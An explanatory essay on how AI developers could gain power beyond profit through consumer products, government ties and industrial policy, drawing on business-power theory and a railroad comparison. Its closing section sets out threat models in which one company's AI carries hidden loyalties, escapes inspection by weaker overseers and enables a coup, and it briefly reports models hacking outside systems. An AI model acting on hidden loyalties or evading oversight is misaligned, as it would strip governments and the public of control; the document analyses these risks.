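# How AI companies could gain power beyond profit through everyday products and ties to government

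## What it means for an AI company to have power beyond profit

AI developers are companies that train their own large general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and xAI. They sell to consumers, businesses and governments, and some governments help them obtain chips, land and electricity. Critics worry that a few of these companies could gain far more influence over public opinion, government decisions and the regulation of their own industry than their revenue suggests, and that the people running them could use that influence for purposes other than making money.

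In this debate, "power" can mean the freedom to charge high prices, the ability to get what one wants from politicians, or a position that other people cannot easily do without. A company may have any one of these and lack the others. OpenAI could have a billion users, for example, and still be unable to double its prices or get a bill through Congress.

### The scale in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses (CTV News). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the same summer, up 350 million in a year, according to the October figures in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, and they do not measure quite the same thing. Google's total includes anyone who opens the app once in a month, whereas OpenAI has usually counted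 ChatGPT's users by the week. People also seem to use ChatGPT more heavily. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI put its monthly web visits and mobile sessions at six times those of the next largest AI app.

OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers at that point, or roughly one for every eighteen weekly users. Advertising brings in some revenue from the rest (a pilot passed an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks), but most ChatGPT users add very little to the company's income, which is the clearest reason why revenue is a poor measure of a developer's reach.

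Besides offering apps, developers embed their models in products that people already use. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine, had more than a billion monthly users of its own by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) concluded from what Google's executives told investors in the autumn that AI Mode, the AI summaries above the search results and ordinary Search are turning into one product. Gemini is the fourteenth Google product to reach a billion users, as Kanchwala notes in *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*. The others include Gmail, Chrome, Maps and the Android phone system, so Google can build Gemini into many widely used products. Microsoft similarly builds its Copilot assistant into Word and Excel, and Meta builds Meta AI into WhatsApp.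 People who encounter an assistant this way get it by default, without choosing it.

Investors value the two leading specialist AI developers at more than $1 trillion each. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it first sought, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 18, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). By December 3, its market value was close to $2.2 trillion, ABC Bourse calculated in *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Apple, at $5.1 trillion, and Microsoft, at $3.8 trillion, are still much larger, based on figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

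The companies' revenue is much smaller than their valuations. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that rate, investors are paying a little over thirty years' revenue for either company. A valuation reflects expected future profit and is a poor measure of power. Anthropic's rose by nearly half in two weeks, during which its hold over its customers can hardly have changed that much. But a high valuation does help a company raise cash. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in a few weeks, including about $26 billion from a private sale of shares to chip companies and two of its competitors, Google and Microsoft.

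### Market, instrumental and structural power

Market power is the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing customers. The most likely AI example is Anthropic's business with other companies. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to large language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, and that revenue from its typical customer was about nine times what it had been a year earlier. But Anthropic could have these numbers with very little market power, if customers are buying more because the product is good and would switch to a better one. In the consumer market, there is direct evidence of competition. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned, and CTV News linked the delay to stronger competition.

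Market power is reflected in the prices customers pay. Political scientists use other terms to describe how companies influence governments. *The Power of Business* (Fuchs and Lederer, 2007) distinguishes between instrumental power, structural power and discursive power, which works through ideas and language.

Instrumental power is influence that a company wins by deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating or hiring former officials. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump at the White House. Basu explains in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the deal amounts to industry self-regulation. Meeting a president to discuss their own oversight is a very visible form of instrumental power, but it is less clear who got their way. Basu writes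 that Trump "extracted" the pact from the companies. Its wording also leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Spending money on politics is a cruder way to gain power. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections and has since said he regrets it, according to ABC News. Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that managers get most of their influence from sources other than campaign donations. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on corporate takeovers. Few voters care about takeover rules, so a politician gains little by mastering them. Politicians and journalists therefore defer to managers, who understand the subject and employ capable lobbyists, and the managers largely get the rules they want. Culpepper calls this quiet politics,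 in contrast to the politics of subjects that anger voters, such as executive pay.

The key variable here is salience, which Culpepper defines as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other issues, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Quiet politics* (2011). *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), the last chapter of his book, states his main finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

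AI as a whole gets intense public attention, which on Culpepper's account ought to weaken the companies, but many specific decisions about it get little. For example, the White House accord provides for outside evaluators, and someone will have to decide who qualifies, what they may look at and whether anybody publishes the results. Very few voters will follow those decisions. Few officials can judge a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) without help from the company that built it, which makes it easy for them to defer to that company.

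Companies also have some influence over an issue's salience, or how much attention it gets. Contributors to a later journal issue on Culpepper's idea, which *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* introduces, argue that people construct salience and that it is not a fixed property of a policy area. Heinrich (2024), in *Beyond formal politics*, uses the term "epistemic business power" for firms' efforts to shape what officials, experts, journalists and the public believe deserves attention. She focuses on strategic communication, meaning campaigns, reports and messaging. An AI developer could also shape these beliefs through its product's answers to people's questions about politics.

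Structural power is influence that a company has because others depend on what it does, even if it never lobbies. The classic account is Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). Lindblom observed that officials in a market economy cannot order anyone to build a factory or hire staff, but voters still blame officials when jobs disappear. Officials therefore have a constant reason to encourage investment and drop policies that might deter it, even without lobbying. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland finds the same pattern in the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government dealt with Musk over Tesla's new factory.

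Basu describes Trump as a president who has tied his reputation to American leadership in AI, and reports his promise not to "stifle" the technology. If Lindblom is right, such a president will hesitate over a strict safety rule even if nobody lobbies him, because a slowdown in AI investment would hurt his reputation. But the promise is equally consistent with successful lobbying, or with Trump believing that AI is good for the country. People can easily claim that structural power is at work, but it leaves few traces that could prove them right.

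Two further cautions apply. Most research on structural power concerns banks and other financial firms, particularly in Britain and the United States, according to the political scientists who wrote Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, so extending it to AI is an extrapolation. And Lindblom was writing about business in general. If one developer stopped investing, its competitors would probably be glad of the chips and the engineers, and the government would lose little. A single AI company has structural power only to the extent that it is hard to replace. (Dependence on a running service may turn out to matter more than dependence on investment, because a supplier can withdraw a service much faster than it can close a factory.)

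Some scholars reject altogether the idea that business holds a privileged position. In the pluralist view, as an essay in The Public Interest describes it, business is one interest group among many, with advantages that others can match, and its influence rises and falls with public opinion, the economy and the skill of particular companies. The AI industry gives this view some support. Developers disagree in public about safety, and Amodei wants frontier development to go more slowly, so officials hear conflicting advice and can choose whom to believe.

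### Two meanings of "beyond financial incentives"

People who say that AI companies have power beyond financial incentives may mean that the companies gain influence as a by-product of seeking profit. Google has ordinary commercial reasons for merging AI answers into Search. But once it has done so, a few decisions by its staff about which sources an answer draws on, or how it handles a disputed question, affect what more than a billion people read, even if nobody at Google has a political aim. Similarly, a government agency that buys a useful tool at a good price may become unable to function without it, even if the company that sold it never planned this.

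Or they may mean that someone uses the influence for aims other than profit, such as advancing a political cause, staying in charge, or acting on a belief about how AI should develop. These aims need not be sinister. The description fits a company that gives up a lucrative contract on moral grounds as well as one whose owner tilts its assistant toward a favorite candidate.

Every large company has some by-product influence. Supermarkets, for example, affect what a whole country eats, yet few people regard them as a threat to self-government. To show that AI is different, one would have to show that its influence is unusually broad, affects unusually important decisions, or is unusually hard to escape.

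Influence used for aims other than profit is hard to identify because most of what a company's leaders do could also have a commercial motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. He may have been putting safety ahead of money. But on the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings before its models began hacking outside systems, which made it a bad time to seek new shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus contains a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", alongside a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company's leaders may well mean the warning, but companies also list risks in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later sue them for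 staying silent.

The two kinds of influence require different evidence. We can study by-product influence without knowing anyone's motives, by asking whether users can leave, whether governments become dependent on cheap contracts, and whether subsidies and lobbying skew the rules. Influence used for other aims depends on motives, so we need to know what company leaders want, how much ownership and voting control they hold, and how they have behaved when a government wanted something they did not. Whether a company can steer its users matters in both cases, because it could use the same means to sell subscriptions or to win an election.

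### Three channels

An AI company could gain either sort of influence through everyday products, relationships with government, and industrial policy, in which a government supports a chosen industry with subsidies, land, loans, purchases, trade rules or shareholdings. Each of these raises its own issues, but it would be more worrying if they reinforced one another.

Everyday products can make it easier for an AI company to sell to government, because an agency whose staff already use ChatGPT or Gemini at home has less training to do if it buys the same product for the office. A large audience also helps with industrial policy, since the company can present its next data center as a public need and not only a benefit to shareholders.

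Government relationships can also bring AI products to consumers. On the morning of the White House accord, Trump launched America.gov, which Basu calls an AI-powered front door to federal services. People who visit such a site to sort out a benefit or a passport use an AI product whether or not they would have chosen one. Federal AI contracts also serve as a recommendation to other buyers and put company staff in regular contact with the officials who will later write rules and award subsidies.

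Industrial policy lowers an AI developer's electricity and chip costs. The developer can then afford to give away more of its product, which brings in more users, and to keep its bids for government work low. If the government also lends to the company or owns part of it, officials gain a financial interest in its success, which may put regulators in the same government in an awkward position.

These channels could reinforce one another, but that is not evidence that they do, and other forces can limit a company's power. A billion users bring publicity, which Culpepper argues weakens business power. A government that is a large customer can threaten to take its money elsewhere, and one that supplies land and loans can attach conditions to them. Close ties give each side leverage over the other, and which side has more depends largely on how easily each could replace the other.

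## The argument that AI companies and government are merging their interests

Governments check the power of companies by taxing them, regulating them and occasionally breaking them up. Critics of the AI industry argue that this check weakens as officials and company leaders come to want the same things. A president who has promised American leadership in AI wants data centers built, the companies want help building them, and a regulator who delays construction disappoints both. On this view, officials gradually lose their reasons to refuse the companies, even without bribery.

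### How market power can turn into political power

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, by the Chicago economist Luigi Zingales (2017), is the best-known account of the mechanism and predates the AI boom. It argues that market power and political power can feed each other in a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that came to rule Florence. A firm with market power has the means and the motive to seek political influence, which it then uses to keep competitors out and gain more market power.

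One of his examples is the English East India Company, which received a fifteen-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the new company to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back. It used further lobbying and bribes to keep the last of its exclusive rights until 1833.

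A small firm in a competitive market has little reason to lobby. According to ProMarket's summary of the theory, lobbying would cost the firm more than its share of the benefit, and competition leaves it no excess profit to spend. A dominant firm has the money, but Zingales puts more weight on its other assets, such as a believable promise of a future job for an official. During the financial crisis, an official had good reason to please JP Morgan but little reason to please Citigroup, which might not have survived. Firms also gain influence if they are among the few employers of people with a particular skill, if they can present their own interest as a noble cause, or if they own data and media or fund research.

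The leading AI developers fit this description well. They are among the few companies that employ people who can train a frontier model, they can describe almost any request as part of a race with China, and their valuations of more than $1 trillion make their job offers look credible.

It is harder to show that these companies have market power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies use. The index adds the squares of every firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Akimitsu puts the use of frontier models at about 1,150, close to the score for nine equal firms, and cloud computing at 1,410. Both are below 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

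The result depends on how the market is defined. If it is narrowed to what businesses spend on connecting their software to language models, Anthropic's 55% share alone would add 3,025 to the index, enough to make the market highly concentrated whatever the other shares are. Even then, a high score may only mean that customers prefer the best product, a caution Akimitsu repeats from earlier antitrust research.

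But AI developers may not need market power to pay for politics. Anthropic's recent cash came from investors, and the fortune Musk drew on for the midterms came mostly from cars and rockets. More competition between AI developers would not take away money that comes from outside the AI market. Competition could even increase political spending. Zingales compares business to a sport in which athletes are more tempted to dope when nearly all the prize money goes to the winner. A developer that expects one or two companies to win the whole market has a reason to seek political favors long before it dominates that market.

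A firm that already dominates acts out of fear, because it has more to lose from a hostile government than a small firm does. Voters may turn against it, or another interest group may persuade politicians to take its profits. Zingales thinks the danger is greatest for firms that owe their position to luck or to having arrived first, since a government can take their profits without destroying much of value. Courts or legislators could, for example, make an AI developer pay for the books and articles it trained on, and states could refuse its data centers. But if the developer's lead depends on engineers who could resign, a government that seized the company might gain very little, which gives the developer some protection that the owner of a railroad or an oil field lacks.

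To complete the loop, a company must use its influence to keep competitors out, and there is little evidence that AI developers have done this. A tax exemption open to every data center raises profits across the industry without protecting any company from its competitors. A developer would need something more selective, such as a safety license that only the largest companies could afford, a ban on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) or a government contract closed to competitors.

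Zingales advises researchers to judge companies' influence by what they get from government rather than by what they spend on lobbying. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenue was $80 billion. Yet the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dropped an antitrust case against the company, even though the agency's staff had concluded that Google unlawfully maintained a monopoly. Staff of Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between early 2009 and October 2015. Zingales's advice is sensible. He also argues that companies can threaten to shut officials out of business careers, and he treats the fact that this rarely happens as proof that the threat works, but it would also be rare if no company ever made the threat.

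A company with close ties to government may also be the weaker partner. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking de facto control of corporations. This is a fair criticism of the loop, but he covers the danger elsewhere in his paper. He notes that in Suharto's Indonesia the ruler gave monopolies to favored businesses, while in Berlusconi's Italy a businessman ran the government. He finds that both kinds of regime use political power in much the same way, to protect and enrich particular firms. His ideal is a state strong enough to enforce the rules but not so strong that it plunders companies. If he is right, it may matter less than one would expect whether Trump extracted the White House safety accord from the AI companies or they obtained it from him.

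### What the AI Now Institute counts as evidence

In its report *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American think tank, urges readers to ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society instead of debating whether ChatGPT is useful. One reason is that judging products one at a time leaves out who controls the computers, data and money behind all of them. Another is that many of the people AI affects never chose it. AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", the institute writes, citing software that manages workers and systems for immigration enforcement. People flagged by such systems can't opt out by cancelling a subscription.

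As its first evidence of concentration, the AI Now Institute lists the leading AI companies. In 2023, several new developers seemed ready to challenge the technology giants. Two years later, the leaders were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other developers and, according to a chapter of the institute's report, have better access to data, talent and customers than other cloud companies do. Google, for example, automatically added Gemini to its office software for business customers and raised the price.

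The institute describes companies that use subsidies and steady public contracts, often for prisons or the military, to make a very expensive bet less risky. It argues that they justify this support as necessary to beat China and use the same argument to portray regulation as an obstacle. It discusses investment in data centers under the heading "Too Big to Fail", a phrase for companies that a government feels it cannot let collapse.

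A later essay by a writer for Hard Reset, reposted by the AI Now Institute, makes the merger claim more directly. It introduces an interview with Sarah West, the institute's co-executive director. The writer argues that the federal government and the biggest AI companies have struck exclusive procurement and land deals that keep power among a few players, and that OpenAI, Oracle and Meta want "long-term marriages" with the Trump administration. The writer also cites the administration's removal of FTC blog posts about open-source AI and consumer protection from when Lina Khan, who campaigned against monopolies, was chair. The deletions suggest that the new leadership disagrees with Khan, but they are weak evidence of an alliance with AI companies because an administration can have many reasons for removing its predecessor's posts. The exclusive deals would be much better evidence if they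 do shut competitors out.

AI Now and Zingales differ on why companies turn to government. In Zingales's loop, companies are strong and want to stay strong. AI Now describes an industry in financial trouble. It wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses, or any in sight, and that companies wanted public money to protect them when the bubble ended. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. Anthropic's market value has since grown about 35-fold, and its quarterly revenue has reached $17 billion. Revenue is not profit, and a bubble can grow for years before it bursts, but Anthropic no longer looks like a company that needs government contracts to survive. AI Now's explanation has therefore become less convincing, and Zingales's more so.

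Anthropic's rise also complicates the claim that the same few firms stay in charge. The list of leading companies has barely changed since 2025, but Anthropic's value has gone from about a fifth of OpenAI's to well above it. AI Now also calls the companies' power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", and it wants the public to disrupt it.

### The railroad comparison

Spending on data centers has prompted comparisons with the railroads of the late nineteenth century. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that US investment in data centers, including their chips and power supply, will total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032. That averages 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than in the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. The paper's figure for railroads is 2.24% a year from 1870 to 1890, according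 to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

In November 2026, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used these numbers to make a political warning in *AI’s railroad to corruption*. The railroads opened the American West to farmers and let them sell their crops in eastern cities, but also made a few industrialists extremely rich. The industrialists formed trusts, alliances that let them charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to leave them alone. Historians call this period the Gilded Age.

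Zuckerman expects AI to concentrate wealth and political power in a similar way. Students could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so only the best-financed companies can try. Those companies then need lawyers and lobbyists to defend their use of other people's writing as training data. He also compares AI companies to railroads, which could make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put tracks and stations. He thinks AI companies will have "hidden influence over our choices" once most people look for information through AI. The law professor Zephyr Teachout (2025) similarly argues that information has replaced land as the most important basis of political and economic power.

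Van Nieuwerburgh himself worries about the financial risks of hidden debt, equipment that quickly becomes outdated, and reliance on a handful of tenants. A huge investment does not necessarily create barons. In a March draft of the same paper, he put spending on the interstate highways at about 1.6% of GDP a year from 1956 to 1973. That spending created no highway barons because the public owned the roads.

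These figures are only roughly comparable. In an October interview, Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled the historical numbers on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, EconoTimes reports. The AI figure includes chips, and computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus. AI investment in buildings and their power supply alone is roughly 1.2% of GDP a year, about half the railroads' share.

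The forecast has also changed quickly. The March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, against 2.4% for railroads over a slightly longer period. The September total averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, forecast an annual rate of $370 billion by mid-2026. Its longer-range forecasts run from $360 billion to $930 billion, depending on how many new projects companies announce. The two studies may not count exactly the same things, and Van Nieuwerburgh's average includes later years in which he expects far more construction. "Larger than the railroads" is a projection, and Zuckerman makes his claim conditional on the estimate.

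According to the March draft, AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025. Even a much smaller boom would give a government good reason to protect it. An official who slows the construction risks being blamed for a recession, which is Lindblom's privileged position of business on an unusually large scale.

The companies doing most of the building do not always make the best-known assistants. Van Nieuwerburgh's five big spenders are Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to a projected $800 billion or more in 2026, when it would exceed the cash their operations bring in for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing power through such companies, and in effect benefit from their good credit. So the structural power that comes from investment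 belongs mainly to the cloud companies, and a developer that rents from them may have little of it.

As AI companies' spending outgrows their cash flow, more of the money comes from banks, property investors and private lenders. This spreads ownership, but it also means that many more institutions would lose money if the boom ended, and would want the government to prevent that.

### Which parts of railroad power carry over to AI

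A farmer with one railroad line nearby had to pay what the railroad charged, but the industry as a whole was far less secure. Fortune (2026) describes "ruinous duplication of lines" before the crash of 1873, and reports that only about 100 of 350 railroad companies paid a dividend in late 1872. Railroads could exploit customers on one route while losing money on another, and could be politically powerful without being reliably profitable. Zingales quotes Collis Huntington, a California railroad baron, who thought it a man's "duty" to bribe a politician who would not otherwise do the right thing. This history suggests that losing money would not necessarily cost AI companies their political influence.

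Someone with an internet connection can reach a dozen AI developers, unlike a town served by a single railroad line. A new developer can also reach customers without building a network across the country. Railroad tracks lasted for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within years, so a developer cannot rely on an early lead for long. However, the constant need for new chips does keep out competitors who cannot raise billions. If AI developers can keep customers from leaving, they will have to do it by other means, such as defaults and switching costs.

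Data centers give companies a more local kind of power, but it shifts toward the state during a project. Zingales gives the example of a customer ordering a specially made machine, who can choose among many manufacturers before signing. Once work has begun, each side is stuck with the other and they bargain again. Similarly, a company looking for a site can make states compete for the project. Once it has put up a $2 billion building, the company cannot move it, although it could in principle move the chips, which cost more. The state may be stuck too, if it has paid for new power lines.

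States seem willing to use their leverage. *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (Henderson, 2026) reports that many are reconsidering tax exemptions they granted before the boom, and that Nevada has trimmed its own. In November 2026, the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, sought a pause on new data centers, according to EconoTimes. Railroad towns had less leverage, because a town could wither if the railroad bypassed it, while a town without a data center can still use ChatGPT.

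The closest match to a railroad's monopoly is further back in the supply chain. Akimitsu gives a score of 8,100 to the advanced packaging of AI chips, where one firm does close to 90% of the work. A single company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market gets the maximum score of 10,000. These suppliers could halt much of the AI industry by withholding what they make, but they do not run assistants with a billion users. Zuckerman's comparison puts both kinds of power in the same hands, but in AI different companies hold them.

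Bringing the railroads and the other great trusts under control took decades. Congress set up a commission to oversee railroad rates in 1887 but did not clearly give it the power to set maximum rates until 1906. Zingales's account of the wider reforms begins with the Tillman Act of 1907, which banned corporate donations to federal candidates, and the Clayton Act of 1914, which made antitrust law easier to enforce. In the 1930s, the New Deal separated commercial from investment banks and broke up layered holding companies, and the Justice Department then pursued monopolies aggressively. These reforms needed politicians willing to act against business, and independent courts and journalists who could expose abuses.

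Some of these tools still work. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist in search, which the AI Now Institute counts as a major victory. Zingales had cited Google's earlier escape from the FTC as an example of corporate influence, but whatever influence the company had did not protect it permanently. The Tillman Act helps less because it does not stop a billionaire like Musk from spending his own money.

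Antitrust law is least useful against the chipmaking bottlenecks, which lie largely in other countries. Akimitsu concludes that governments can counter them only with export controls and industrial policy. A government that did this would subsidize and protect parts of the AI industry to make it less concentrated, but it would also give officials and companies more of the shared interests that worry AI Now.

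## The argument that dependence could let one company overpower a state

The companies that Zingales and the AI Now Institute describe want something from the government, such as a monopoly, a contract or protection from a crash. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry about a later stage, in which a government needs one AI company so badly that it can no longer overrule it. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, makes the argument in a few paragraphs. It depends on five claims:

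1. People come to need AI to defend themselves against AI. This has already happened in software security, and is mostly a forecast for policing, finance and war.
2. AI greatly speeds up AI research. Some speed-up has begun, but a very large one is a forecast.
3. The leading company's advantage of a few months grows into a gap that its competitors cannot close. This is a forecast.
4. Police and armed forces have to rely on that one company. This is also a forecast.
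5. The company's leaders can use this reliance against the government, and nobody is able to stop them. This is the most speculative claim, and events in 2026 count against it for now.

### Defense that needs AI

Cotra begins by noting that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If AI lets people commit fraud faster than human auditors can read the accounts, the auditors will need AI too. Similarly, she thinks people may need AI to filter propaganda, and only other drones may be fast enough to stop small armed drones.

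Her best present-day example is software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders through a program described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

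Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part of the work was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and many partners were also using the model to write the repairs. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company benefits from impressive ones. Still, anyone who searches code by hand is at a serious disadvantage against an attacker with a model like this, so Cotra's first claim seems right for software.

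The argument is less certain outside software. A bank can delay suspicious transfers, and a government can restrict drone sales, even if their AI is less capable than the attacker's. Software is an unusually favorable case for the argument because an AI model can attack and defend software without factories or troops.

### Who gets the defense first

Glasswing is also an example of a private company deciding who can defend themselves first. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, choosing those where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic set it, and a regional hospital or a small country's tax office would probably not have met it. Anthropic had by then admitted about 200 organizations, though it expects hundreds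 of thousands of organizations and individuals to need the most advanced security tools.

Selling the model to everyone would have given it to attackers too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry should have time to prepare. Whoever first has such a model must limit access to it, at least for a while, and the disagreement is about who should set the limits.

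The government had some say over access. The National Security Agency was among the first 50 or so organizations with access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The administration objected when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic made its larger expansion in June after working for several weeks with partners, the security industry and the US government.

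The chosen organizations' head start was also short. About two months after the restricted release, Anthropic opened a model of the same class, called Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A two-month head start gives the chosen companies an advantage, but not enough for anyone to overpower a country. Cotra argues that the same two months could matter far more if progress were faster.

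### How a lead of months becomes a lead of years

Cotra estimates that the top developers have been within a few months of one another for about two years. She thinks this could change around what she calls AI research parity, the point at which removing the AI would slow research more than removing the human researchers.

AI already does part of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a safety researcher changed his forecast for 2026 from slower progress than in 2025 to faster progress, and noted that more useful AI itself speeds up AI research.

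An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the size of a lead. Company A is three months ahead of company B. An "ordinary month" is the progress either company makes in a month before its research speeds up. The example starts when A's AI begins to speed up A's research. B reaches that point three months later and speeds up in the same way.

| Invented case | Gap at the start, in ordinary months | Gap after three months | Gap after six months |
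|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each becomes ten times faster | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Each doubles its speed every month | 3 | 14 | 112 |

In the tenfold case, A makes 30 ordinary months of progress while B is still making the last three before its own speedup. In the doubling case, A makes 2, 4 and then 8 ordinary months of progress in its first three months, for a total of 14. Over the next three months, A makes 16, 32 and 64, while B makes its own 14. B is still three months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown to 112 months, or more than nine years, of progress at the old pace.

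In late 2023, thirty months before Mythos Preview, no AI model could have found security flaws on anything like the same scale. A thirty-month lead could therefore decide a contest over software, although nobody knows how much it would help in a war.

The example leaves out most of what could help B. B might hire A's engineers, learn from A's published work or use A's product in its own research. The doubling would stop if both companies ran short of chips for experiments or found each advance harder than the last. There is little evidence on how long the acceleration would last, which matters more than how it starts.

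A company can also have more capable AI than its customers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. During a rapid acceleration in AI progress, a government that bought the public version would get a far weaker model than the company had internally.

### Reliance on a single supplier

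Cotra writes that if one company's AI became much better than everyone else's, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." Police and armed forces would also depend on the company. She thinks that if the company had trained its AI to be loyal to its own values or its chief executive's orders, the US government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. The company might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

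A customer normally protects itself by inspecting what it buys. Forethought warns that a company with a large enough lead could become both the main supplier of military AI and the only organization with the expertise to check it. Forethought adds that a less capable inspector could miss a model's hidden loyalties. The government could still pass laws and give orders, but it would need the company's help to find out whether the company was obeying them.

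Seizing a country has always required other people's cooperation, and Forethought's paper "AI-Enabled Coups" warns that AI could remove that requirement. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay or leak, but AI systems that replaced them might obey. The replacement would not have to be complete, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup when other forces stayed out of the way. The paper considers heads of state and military officials likely plotters, as well as companies. The risk it describes depends on AI much more capable than anything available when it was published in April 2025.

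So far, the US government seems to want Anthropic's technology without being under the company's control. In April 2026, officials were negotiating to use Mythos in federal agencies while the administration was still trying to blacklist the company as a security risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The government therefore depends on Anthropic to some extent, since it wants a product from a company it is trying to punish.

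Two months later, the government showed that it could still give orders to an AI company. On June 12, it told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more restricted model. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified but switched off both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). By July 1, Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

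This is good evidence against the idea that an AI company can already defy Washington. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about three days, and few hospitals or army units can have come to depend on it so quickly. Officials would find it much harder to switch off a system that had run their defenses for years.

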